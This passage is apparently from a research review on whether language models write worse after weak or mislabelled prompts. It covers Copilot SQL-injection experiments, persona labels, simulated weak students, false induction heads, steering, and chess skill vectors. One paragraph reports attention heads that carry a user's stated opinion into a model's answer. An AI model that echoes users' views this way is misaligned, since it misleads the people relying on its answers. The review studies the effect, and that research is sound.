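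| Vulnerable database function added | 17 of 18 | 94% |

The two names moved the result in opposite directions, but 25 programs per prompt is too few to show much. If we treat the programs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 36% for Petrov and about 26% to 67% for Pearce. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as the one between Pearce and the control would occur about 14% of the time even if the name made no difference. The figure for the gap between the two names is about 3%, but this is weaker evidence than it would be alone because it is one of 136 possible comparisons among 17 prompts. Each name also appeared in only one prompt, so we can't separate its effect from that of any small change to the file.

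Small changes to the prompt did seem to matter. Twelve of the 16 variations produced a larger number of vulnerable programs than the control, including one that asked for the function "in a secure manner", which produced ten. The control prompt's wording may have happened to produce unusually few, in which case the 11 vulnerable programs under Pearce's name are close to normal.

Author inference also makes no clear prediction for Pearce's name. The name was presumably rare in Copilot's training data, and an unfamiliar name should barely change Copilot's estimate of the author's skill. Petrov's name is a better test, but it probably appears in urllib3's files, so Copilot could imitate that library's style without estimating his competence.

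Code samples had a much larger effect than either name. Surface continuation easily explains this, because the new function needs a database command much like the one already in the file. Author inference explains it only if the model infers a kind of author who almost always writes commands vulnerable to SQL injection. Such an author is plausible, since a programmer who has never heard of the attack may well write them by habit.

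The misspellings suggest a careless author but contain no security flaw for the model to copy, and they more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. But removing the function's comment had almost the same effect, and a missing comment is much weaker evidence of carelessness.

### Telling an assistant that it is an expert

Later studies of labels are much larger, but nearly all test assistant models, and they usually tell the model who it is instead of who wrote the text. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles, from "mother" to "software engineer", on 2,410 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. They used models from four families, including Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. No role gave significantly better results than the question alone, and some gave worse ones. Matching the role to the subject,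 such as a lawyer for legal questions, raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points compared with an unrelated role.

For any given question, at least one role usually led to the right answer. But with 162 roles, this would often happen by luck, and the methods Zheng and colleagues tried for picking the role in advance did little better than choosing at random.

They also compared "You are a lawyer" with "You are talking to a lawyer". The second kind of prompt gave slightly better answers, which author inference doesn't easily explain, because that prompt describes the reader rather than the writer. But the difference was small, and people may well write more carefully for a professional.

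If telling a model that an expert wrote the text doesn't improve its output, that is only weak evidence against author inference, because the model may already be near its ceiling. Calling a model an expert can't supply a fact it never learned, and an assistant's prior may already favour a competent writer. In the two-programmer example with a 99% prior for the careful programmer, a label that careful programmers are eight times as likely to have lowers the predicted error rate only from 5.35% to 5.04%. An equally strong label for carelessness raises it to 7.6%. Labels for low skill should therefore be a better test of author inference than labels for high skill, at least in an assistant.

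*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine assistant models from three families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with 21,575 questions in total. Telling a model it was an expert usually helped or made no significant difference, but it hurt in some tasks. The researchers also told the models they had one of six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points per level, or about 3.5 points from bottom to top. For the largest Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models, accuracy followed the order of education levels in 51% to 88% of tasks, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear order.

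So a statement about education can affect the quality of answers, but not by much. Even this small effect calls for caution, because in the same study, telling a model that its name was Gustavo or that its favourite colour was red sometimes lowered accuracy too, in the worst cases by almost 30 points. Those figures exaggerate the typical effect because they are the worst results among 12 names or six colours, but irrelevant labels also lowered accuracy on average. A favourite colour is hardly evidence of poor mathematics, so this drop must have another cause, such as an association with particular words or the disruptive effect of any unusual sentence in the prompt.

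A drop after the word "uneducated" could have the same cause, so comparing one label with another is better than comparing a label with none. The education labels suit this comparison because they differ by only a few words, and the rough ordering of their results is harder to explain as a general disturbance. The ordering might still come from word association, since a phrase like "primary school" tends to appear near simple text. Zheng and colleagues looked for such associations and found only weak ones. The correlation between a prompt's similarity to the question and the model's accuracy was at most 0.39, and it was close to zero in their largest Qwen model.

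An assistant may also treat a label such as "uneducated" as a request for uneducated answers. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports research in which the models most optimised to follow instructions gained the most from personas in tone and safety but lost the most factual accuracy. We would expect this if a persona works partly as a request. But when Luz de Araujo and colleagues explicitly told models to let a persona's knowledge shape their answers, the answers did not consistently match the personas better.

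### Asking for a weak student

Educational researchers want to use models as simulated students, so that they can test exam questions and teaching software without a classroom. Their work provides the most detailed evidence on whether a model can write below its own standard, but in much of it the prompt explicitly asks for mistakes.

The prompt in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives the model the correct answer and the student's ability level, and explains that students at the lowest levels "might get the answer correct by chance". A model that answers badly after such a prompt is following directions, and need not have learned from its training text how weak students write.

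Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from a national assessment of American schools, for which real students' results are available. When not told to act as students, the strong general-purpose models beat the average student in every grade. The simplest prompt for simulating a student told the model to act as an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12. The most elaborate was close to an order, telling the model to decide whether such a student would get the question right and, if not, to choose the most plausible wrong answer.

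These prompts changed the models' scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across both subjects and all three grades. The models evidently responded to the stated grade without accurately estimating the ability it implies. This is compatible with author inference, because a model could infer a writer's ability and get it wrong. But such errors make the view harder to test, because we can't predict how far a given label should lower the score.

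Models seem able to reproduce the kinds of mistakes beginners make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) told five models to write Java programs that each contained exactly one logical error a student might make. They compared the results with about 74,000 incorrect student submissions for the same 37 problems. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the most balanced results, with varied errors that were often close to real ones. Two of the researchers examined 401 real and generated programs without knowing which were which, and the team concluded that the generated errors were functionally indistinguishable from students' own.

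A model that can do this has some of the knowledge that author inference requires, but it used that knowledge because it was told to produce an error. Keramati and colleagues say they asked for errors explicitly because ordinary prompts usually produce correct or nearly correct code.

### How models imitate weak writing

Essays show more of a writer's habits than a multiple-choice answer or a short program. *SWIM* (Do, Kontak and Sachan, 2026) gave models an essay question and target scores for qualities such as content, organisation and word choice. It then measured how well an automatic grader's scores for the essays agreed with the targets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With the best prompts, average agreement was 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.15 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

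The models adjusted the content of their writing more successfully than its form. With one of the best prompts, Claude's agreement was about 0.70 on qualities related to content and 0.46 on those related to form. When the targets were low, its essays had about as many grammatical errors as those of real weak students, but in other ways they were caricatures. Claude left out capitals far too often, making 12.6 capitalisation errors per 100 words, compared with 0.65 in the real essays. Its sentences were also too short and simple, averaging 1.5 clauses against the students' 3.2.

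This suggests a way to distinguish the effect of a stated label from that of an inferred author. If a model's code after a weak prompt contained the same exaggerated, superficial faults, the model might be reproducing a stereotype of a bad programmer. Subtle errors like those real beginners make would suggest that the model had learned them from beginners' code.

Writing samples again helped where descriptions fell short. Adding five scored student essays to the prompt improved agreement for every model and both styles of prompt. Training helped even more. Qwen2.5-7B's agreement rose from 0.15 with its best prompt to 0.47 after Do and colleagues trained it on real essays paired with their scores. Its weak essays then had more realistic sentences, but still only about a quarter as many spelling mistakes as the students' essays. *PS²* (2026) also trains its weakest simulated student, but on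 artificially generated conceptual and procedural errors.

Do and colleagues suspect that training for fluent, correct answers makes it hard for assistants to write badly on purpose. A base model might therefore respond to the same label much more readily.

### A child's speech without the child's age

A label that lowers quality shows that the model can write as a weaker author, but not that it does so when it reads weak writing without a label. One study comes closer to testing this by comparing a stated label with a sample of the speaker's language.

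In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Each conversation included a test of whether the child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one test, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, while most children from about four realise he will look in the cupboard.

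The simulated children generally used more complex language and gave more correct answers as the age stated in the prompt increased. However, GPT-4 often performed too well for the stated age, and it frequently answered the chocolate question correctly even when simulating a one-year-old.

In another version, the prompt asked the model to explain child development as an expert before continuing the conversation. One reply, written as a two-year-old, gave the correct answer, "Cupboard!", followed by a note explaining that a child of this age would get it wrong. The note shows that the model meant to answer incorrectly, which makes this a clear case of a label working as an instruction.

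The third version is the most relevant to weak prompts. It gave no age and opened with about 100 lines of real conversation between a parent and a child. Milička and colleagues report that the models picked up cues from this speech and applied them in the false-belief tests. They say this version was the most effective for imitating a particular age, although in their abstract they also single it out as a version where GPT-4 was too accurate. In their conclusion, they suggest that it worked better for GPT-3.5.

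If the models did answer worse after younger children's speech, that is good evidence that they inferred something about the speaker, because short, simple sentences don't contain a wrong answer about Maxi's chocolate for the models to copy. But they may have inferred the child's age rather than a general level of ability. The false-belief tests are famous, and Milička and colleagues think it plausible that the training data included them. A model that inferred the speaker was three could have repeated the answer that three-year-olds give in those tests, "drawer".

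The conversation also made the model's role unusually clear, because the parent had just asked the child a question and the next line was the child's reply. By contrast, a programmer who asks an assistant to finish a badly written file wants the assistant's best work, so a model could correctly infer the programmer's skill and still have no reason to imitate it.

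## Which parts of the network carry the loss of quality?

A model can write the same text whether it is inferring an author or copying a pattern, so researchers have also looked inside models for the parts that cause bad answers after bad examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) did this for text classification, where a model sorts short texts into categories such as "positive" and "negative".

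The researchers used 14 datasets on subjects such as film reviews, hate speech and news. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new text for the model to label. In some prompts every label was correct, while in others the labels were permuted so that all texts of one kind had the same wrong label, such as "Sports" for every business story. They also tried random labels, and prompts in which half the labels were correct and half permuted.

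GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, did worse after every kind of flawed prompt. With 40 examples, its accuracy was 28 percentage points lower after permuted labels than after correct ones. The gap was 15 points for random labels and 12 for half-correct labels.

Part of each gap may exist because correct labels help, since a model that ignored random labels would still do worse than one that had learned something from correct labels. With permuted labels, though, GPT-J clearly learned the errors. On the nine datasets with more than two labels, it chose the specific wrong label taught by the prompt twice as often by 40 examples. If the permuted labels had only made it less accurate, its mistakes would have been spread over all the wrong labels. Copying explains this easily. Author inference can explain it too, but only if the inferred author believes in that particular mistaken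 labeling scheme.

### Where the answers diverge

A language model normally converts its activations into token probabilities only after the last layer. Halawi and colleagues used a method called the *logit lens*, which applies the same conversion after an earlier layer, as if the later layers did not exist:

scores after layer L = W × normalise(activations after layer L)

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The method needs no training. Unlike a probe, it detects an answer only if that answer is already in the form the model uses for its output.

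In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels in the prompt were right or wrong. It then diverged at the *critical layer*, where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to keep rising when the labels were right and to fall when they were wrong.

When the researchers removed every layer after the sixteenth, GPT-J's average accuracy after permuted labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while its accuracy after correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing just the attention heads in those late layers raised accuracy after permuted labels almost as much, to 47.6%. Removing just the other main component of those layers, which processes each token separately, raised it only to 38.0%. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the late layers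 apparently lower accuracy through what their attention heads retrieve from the examples.

So GPT-J had a better answer partway through its computation than the one it gave. But the late layers account for less than half of the 28-point gap, since about 16 points remained when those layers were removed.

The effect also varied. In the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, cutting the late layers raised accuracy after prompts with permuted labels by less than one point on average. On one set of film reviews, accuracy rose and later fell with only ten of the 15 prompt formats. But Llama-2-7B, the most recent of the 11 models, did better on all 14 datasets when the researchers read its answer after layer 19 instead of at the end.

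### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues suspected that the late heads included a relative of the induction head, which promotes whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. They call this relative a *false induction head* and define it by three properties:

- It attends mainly to the labels of earlier examples.
- It favours labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new input.
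- It raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

The illustration uses a toy task of sorting words as plants or vegetables, as sports, or as animals. The flawed prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport". When the new word is "beet", a false induction head attends to the label after each of those three vegetables and promotes "sport".

To find such heads, the researchers gave every head a score for the first two properties:

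score = attention to labels after same-class inputs − (attention to labels after other inputs) / (number of labels − 1)

With three labels, a head that puts 60% of its attention on labels after vegetables and 20% on labels after other words scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels scores about zero. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer.

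They then took the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores on the toy task, about 1% of the total, and set their output to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with permuted labels, and it lowered accuracy after correct labels by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. The benefit varied by dataset; for example, the gap shrank by 55% on the film reviews but by 15% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

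The third property also held. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the difference was close to zero.

### What the five heads leave unexplained

This is some of the best evidence that copying is a cause of worse answers, because accuracy improved when the researchers removed the suspected attention heads. They had chosen those heads using a toy task, so the choice was not tailored to the datasets where accuracy improved.

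About three-fifths of the gap remained, however. Some of this may be due to other copying heads, since removing 15, 35 or 75 heads on the toy task helped more than removing five. The researchers also mention that setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the rest of the network, which might hide part of the benefit. Replacing the output with its average value is less disruptive. But Yin and Steinhardt got similar results with either method in experiments on other heads, as did Ye and colleagues, so disruption is probably not the main reason the gap remained.

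The remainder could also include an effect of inferred competence, but the experiment can't detect one because the permutation gave every class a wrong label. A better test would mislabel only the vegetables and check whether the model became worse at labelling sports. If the model inferred that the labeller was less competent, its accuracy on sports should fall too, even though a false induction head would have only correct sports labels to copy.

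The heads do more than match tokens, since "beet" appears nowhere among the examples. This rules out the simplest version of surface continuation, in which the model only repeats strings it has already seen. To attend to the right labels, a head needs information from earlier layers about which inputs belong to the same class, which may be why the heads appear late in the network. But grouping vegetables together doesn't require the model to judge the person who labelled them.

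Removing the five heads also closed less of the gap when the errors were less regular. It closed 39% of the gap for permuted labels, 31% for random labels and 15% for half-correct labels, which are probably the closest of the three to ordinary carelessness. The gaps for random and half-correct labels are smaller and noisier, though. Removing random heads widened them by 19% and 17%, and on some datasets removing the five chosen heads widened them too.

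### A mistake or a new rule?

After 40 examples in which every business story is labeled "Sports", a reasonable reader might conclude that "Sports" now means business. A model that answers "Sports" would then be doing the task as the prompt defines it, and its answers would look worse only because the researchers scored them against the old meanings.

Halawi and colleagues tested a version of this objection on one dataset by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". They reasoned that if the model simply learned what each label stood for, its intermediate answers should look the same with either pair of labels. But after a prompt full of wrong labels, intermediate layers favoured the true label more often than chance only with the real words. The researchers conclude that the truth of the labels matters.

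The test shows that the ordinary meaning of the words influences the intermediate layers. But a model that had fully learned the swap might also compute the ordinary label first and then exchange it, so the model may still have learned a new rule.

Ye and colleagues interpret the experiment this way, treating both the permuted labels and their own off-by-one sums as a two-step task, z = f(g(x)). Here g is ordinary classification or addition, and f exchanges the labels or adds one. They found a similar late divergence in Gemma-2, a newer model with 42 layers, where the scores after correct and off-by-one sums began to differ clearly after layer 25. They also warn against removing such heads to make models more truthful, because the heads behind the off-by-one answers help with useful tasks such as ciphers.

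*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) runs a similar experiment but counts the swapped label as the correct answer. All the models it tested learned the swap, including a version of Mamba-2, which has no attention heads. A model can therefore learn consistently wrong labels without false induction heads, even if GPT-J relies on them.

Permuted labels are a fair comparison for some flaws, but most sloppy prose and code has no fixed rule that turns good work into bad. Halawi and colleagues defend the realism of permuted labels by pointing out that people often make consistent mistakes, such as an inexperienced programmer using the wrong name for a method throughout a file. A programmer who always pastes user input into database commands is also following a consistent rule. But an essay with a weak argument in one paragraph and a muddled sentence in the next has no obvious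 label for a false induction head to copy, so we may learn little from the 38.9% figure about how a model continues such an essay.

### Evidence from newer models

*Overthinking the Truth* tested 11 models dating from 2019 to 2023, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Three were instruction-tuned and showed the same late drop in accuracy, but their training was much lighter than a current assistant's. Later studies use newer models, though still fairly small ones, because this work requires access to a model's activations. These studies examine related behaviour more often than they repeat the original experiment.

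*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies ten attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. None of the ten meets both of the paper's criteria for an induction head, which only seven of the model's 1,024 heads meet. The ten heads also have this effect when the user describes an answer without using any of its words, so a wrong statement in a prompt can influence the output other than by token copying. However, an assistant may have learned to agree with users for reasons unrelated to flawed code, so these heads may not be the ones that matter after a weak prompt.

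Copying may also depend on an estimate of something the text never states. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models have to predict sequences whose structure depends on an unstated context. Some attention heads encode this context. Switching off the heads with the clearest encoding reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other heads, which had almost no effect in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. If something similar happens after flawed examples, induction heads could do the copying while an estimate of the author or the type of document influences what they copy.

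The importance of copying heads also depends on whether the prompt contains what the model needs to copy. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) compares prompts with and without the label the model needs. In the usual setting, where the label was present, removing induction heads did more damage than removing previous-token heads, but it did less when the label was absent. Halawi and colleagues' longest prompts almost always contained the wrong label, whereas most of the lines a model writes to complete a badly written function don't already appear in the prompt.

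### One belief, two ways to shift it

Removing heads can show which parts of a network matter, but not whether they contribute to a single estimate. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* approaches this by combining prompts with steering. It proposes that both shift the same *belief*, meaning the probability that the model in effect gives to a concept such as a persona. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior. The equation is:

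log odds of the concept = a × m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting log odds. The coefficients a and γ set how much the steering and the examples count, and α makes each additional example count for less than the one before.

The concept becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples needed:

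N* = (−(a × m + b) / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

With the invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 36 examples without steering. Steering towards the concept with a strength of 1 reduces this to 16, and steering away from it with the same strength raises it to 64.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. Each question asked whether the model would make a statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get one's way. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to give the persona's answer to a new question, with and without steering.

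They fitted the four constants to part of the data and predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona's answer became the more likely one.

This is good evidence that examples and steering combine in a simple way, at least for these personas. A change in activations can make up for a known number of examples, as we would expect if both act on one internal variable. The fit is weaker evidence of Bayesian reasoning, because the probabilities follow smooth S-shaped curves, which an equation with four adjustable constants should be able to fit well. The researchers also fitted averages over many prompts, not individual answers.

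The equation isn't evidence for author inference over copying either. The researchers found similar results when the model had to learn permuted labels for financial news, where the "concept" was a labelling rule and no persona was involved. Since the equation works for both a narcissist and a label swap, we can't use it to determine which kind of thing a model infers from bad code.

Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and the pattern broke down when steering was very strong. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at all. The equation treats a concept as either present or absent, whereas writers differ in skill by degrees. None of the personas was more or less competent than another, so the study doesn't show whether steering towards "careless programmer" could substitute for a few flawed functions in a prompt.

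### Features for errors and expertise

If author inference is right, a general language model should contain a variable for the writer's competence. The closest work on code is a search for signs that the model itself is about to fail. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) studied the base model Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 short Python problems. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They read these features at the end of each prompt, before the model had written any code, and looked for ones that predicted whether its solution would pass the tests.

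They describe their best feature for predicting errors as reliable, with an F1 score of 0.821. This score combines the share of failures the feature caught (98.5%) with the share of its warnings that were right (70.3%). But a rule that flagged every solution would score 0.82 if 70% of the solutions failed. On another measure, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, the feature scored only about 0.6. It therefore seems to distinguish good solutions from bad ones only weakly.

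Steering with a different feature, associated with correct code, fixed 4% of wrong solutions and broke 15% of correct ones. Permanently removing that feature's direction from the network broke 84% of correct solutions, compared with 19% for a control feature. After the removal, the model often wrote only comments or nothing, which suggests that the feature helps it produce code at all. Changing a variable for competence should instead make the code better or worse while leaving it recognisable as code.

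The prompts also contained only a problem description and three tests, with no flawed code. A feature that predicts failure after such a prompt may reflect the problem's difficulty. To connect the feature with weak prompts, researchers would have to show that bugs in the context activate it and that it then makes unrelated bugs more likely.

The closest finding on competence itself concerns the person using the model. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, collected statements typical of experts, such as one about having studied a topic for years, and statements typical of beginners. In three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activations for the beginners' statements from those for the experts' to get an "expertise" vector.

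When a user asked a professional question and mentioned working in that field, the activations generally lay further in the vector's expert direction than when the user mentioned an unrelated job. Adding the vector to the activations made the models' answers more complex, as measured by two standard reading-level formulas, and subtracting it made them simpler.

The vector also affected how the models judged people other than the user. The models read CVs for a job in information technology and decided whether to hire each applicant. Gemma-2-2B hired 50% of applicants without steering, 75% with steering towards expertise and 25% with steering away from it. For Llama-3-8B, the shares were 95%, 99% and 41%. This effect on judgements of other people makes the vector a better candidate for a general representation of competence.

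However, the representation also shifted with a user's stated race, gender or income, sometimes without a change in the reading level of the answers, so it does not measure skill alone. Reading level is also a poor measure of quality, because a good answer for a beginner is often simpler than one for an expert but just as correct.

This vector has not been shown to do everything that author inference requires. Fuentes and Mueller built it from explicit statements about experience, whereas a weak prompt usually offers only a sample of the writer's work. They also measured how a model writes for an expert reader and did not test whether it writes as an expert would. Researchers have found a vector for player skill in a model trained only on chess games. However, none of these studies of general models shows that reading bad work lowers an internal estimate of the writer's skill and that this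 lower estimate makes the model's own work worse.

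## Models trained on authors of known skill: chess and arithmetic

Nobody has measured how competent most internet writers are, so it is hard to tell whether a model has estimated their competence correctly. But chess players have ratings, usually Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when they lose. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points against them. Chess games are also easy to write as text, with a few characters for each move, such as "Nf3" for a knight moving to the square f3. Researchers can therefore train a language model on games without including the ratings, then use the ratings to check what the model has learned about the players.

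### Reading skill from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess server. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and the smaller had 8 layers and 25 million. Both were trained only to predict the next character in a list of moves, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It was not repeating memorized games, because all 100 games in a sample had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn.

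Karvonen then trained a probe to predict the rating of the player with the white pieces from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points. A small error was easy to achieve because most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, and even a probe on an untrained network with random weights was off by only 215 points. Karvonen therefore switched to an easier question, whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe got this right 90.5% of the time with the larger model, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network of the same size.

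The untrained network presumably beats chance because its activations still depend on the characters it reads, and weak players make different moves from strong ones. Training accounts for the other 21 points, but even that gain doesn't prove that the model estimates skill. Another probe identified what was on each square of the board with 99.6% accuracy, so the skill probe might simply be adding up the pieces, since a player who is a queen down by turn 25 is probably weak.

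One detail counts against this. Information about the board was already clear by layer 12 of 16, while the skill probe was most accurate at the final layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model works out the position and the plausible moves while it estimates the player's skill, and that the estimate then influences which move it picks. Testing this requires changing the estimate and checking whether the moves change.

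### Changing the skill estimate

Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a skill vector. During play, he added the vector to the model's activations to make its moves stronger, or subtracted it to make them weaker. The opponent was Stockfish, a leading chess program, on its weakest setting (a rating of about 1300). The models played 5,000 games in each condition, some from the standard starting position and others after 20 random moves. A draw counted as half a win.

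| Model and starting board | No steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard board | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drops in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because most disturbances to a network make it play worse. Karvonen used only settings that left more than 98% of moves legal, which rules out gross damage, but a model can still play badly with legal moves. Testing a random vector of the same size would help show how much of the drop comes from disturbance alone.

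An improvement is much harder to produce by accident than a decline. On standard boards, adding the vector improved play only slightly, possibly because there was little room for improvement. The average rating in the training games was 1690, which is higher than the model's own playing strength, so the model was probably already playing about as well as it could. After 20 random moves, however, adding the vector raised the larger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The vector contains no information about the position on the board, so the model must have had considerable ability that it was not using after the random moves.

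### Weak players or strange boards?

Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like weak players' moves. Strong players don't give up pieces for no reason, so a model given 20 random moves should infer low skill and predict more low-skill moves. On this reading, the model plays badly because bad play is the most accurate prediction of how such a game would continue.

As with the buggy Codex prompts, another possible explanation is that the input is unusual. Twenty random moves lead to positions that hardly ever occur in real games, so the model may play them badly whatever it infers about the players.

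Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games that began with random moves, and it classed 99.4% of them as low-skill. This agrees with the weak-player reading but isn't decisive, because the probe has only two classes, weak and strong, and none for games that resemble neither. Strange positions might shift the activations towards the "weak" side for reasons unrelated to skill. A probe also trained on strong players' games from bizarre positions would be more convincing.

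A reader of Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, suggested that a random opening might instead push any game towards an even result. A pull towards 50% could not by itself take a win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%, but Karvonen tested the idea by having two settings of Stockfish play each other. The stronger setting won 81.2% of the points both from standard boards and after 20 random moves, so random openings don't level out differences in skill. Unfamiliarity could still explain the drop, because Stockfish searches ahead from whatever position it faces and relies much less on familiar ones.

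A chess model with no weak players to imitate provides evidence that unfamiliarity alone can harm performance. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model on positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. The model's input is only the current board, not the moves that led there, so it has little basis for inferring the players' skill. The researchers removed odd positions, such as boards with three white queens, from the training data and used them as tests.

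On ordinary test boards, the model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 56.3% of the time, compared with 30.5% on boards with too many pieces of one kind. The share of its moves that were among Stockfish's top ten also fell, from 94.2% to 43.1%, so the drop was not just due to having more good moves to choose from. But on puzzles with the same kinds of oddity, accuracy barely changed, from 70.5% to 67.7%. A strange board can therefore make a network play much worse or barely affect it. The odd boards also tend to come from late in a game, so they differ from ordinary boards in more than familiarity. These results don't establish how much 20 random moves should weaken Karvonen's model.

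Two features of Karvonen's results favour the weak-player reading. First, the skill vector is the difference between strong and weak play in ordinary games, and there is no obvious reason why it should help with unfamiliar positions. Second, the larger model's win rate was 20 percentage points higher than the smaller model's on standard boards, but only one point higher after random moves. Adding the skill vector widened the gap again to 12 points. If both models were imitating weak players, the larger model's extra ability would go unused until the vector was added, which is consistent with these results. The loss from a bad opening was also greater in the larger model, as it was for Codex.

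This doesn't settle the matter, because a vector that generally improves move selection might help on any board where the model isn't already playing as well as it can. Both readings may well be partly right. Adding the vector restored about half of what the larger model had lost and slightly less than half of what the smaller one had lost. Karvonen first reported the steering results in the post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, where he says it is difficult to tell whether the rest of the loss comes from unfamiliar positions or from the crudeness of the steering.

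### What the skill vector is a vector of

The weak players whose games were used to derive the skill vector were trying to win. If that vector also controls play after random moves, then the network represents aimlessness and low skill as at least partly the same thing, which is close to the author-inference explanation. This weakens the surface-continuation explanation, in which the model simply follows aimless moves with more aimless moves.

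It is less clear whether the model estimates the skill of one player or the level of the whole game. Chess servers generally pair people of similar strength, so Black's moves are evidence about White's skill. In Karvonen's test, both sides' moves were random, and the skill vector also came from whole games. A model that inferred only the type of document, such as "a beginners' game" or "an experts' game", would give much the same results. A test to separate the two explanations would need to have the model continue games in which one side plays well and the other badly.

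Karvonen's models also do only one kind of work, playing chess. The win rate measures the vector's effect on whole games, but not whether poor openings lead the model to play poor endgames, which would be the closest counterpart to a bad loop leading to a missing input check. His tests also don't include the most natural weak prompt, a game that real beginners started and the model has to finish.

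### Weak play with the knowledge intact

If a model has inferred that the player to move is weak, it could produce a weak move in two ways. It might stop representing what a weak player would overlook, such as a threat to the queen, or it might represent the threat and output a move that ignores it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Maia-2, a network that predicts human players' moves, including their mistakes.

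Maia-2 receives the board and the ratings of both players, in 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so it doesn't have to infer how good the player is. Models that imitate human chess are commonly given the player's rating. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), for example, gives its model a mixture of a learned "weak" vector and a learned "strong" one. The mixture is all weak for a player rated 500, all strong for one rated 3000, and half of each for one rated 1750. *Chessformer* (2026) uses a similar mixture. In the formula for author inference, these models start with the author already known and only have to learn how such an author moves. Results on Maia-2 are therefore evidence about how a network produces weak play, but not about whether a network would infer weakness from a sample.

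Jiao and colleagues selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move from some higher rating upward. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. They then defined 172 facts about a position that a program can check, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces more valuable than itself, or whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. For each fact and each rating, they trained a probe to detect the fact in Maia-2's activations.

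The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained at one rating also worked at the others. Accuracy fell only to about 93% in the worst case, when probes trained at the highest rating were applied to activations at the lowest. So Maia-2 represents a threat about equally well whether or not its next move addresses it.

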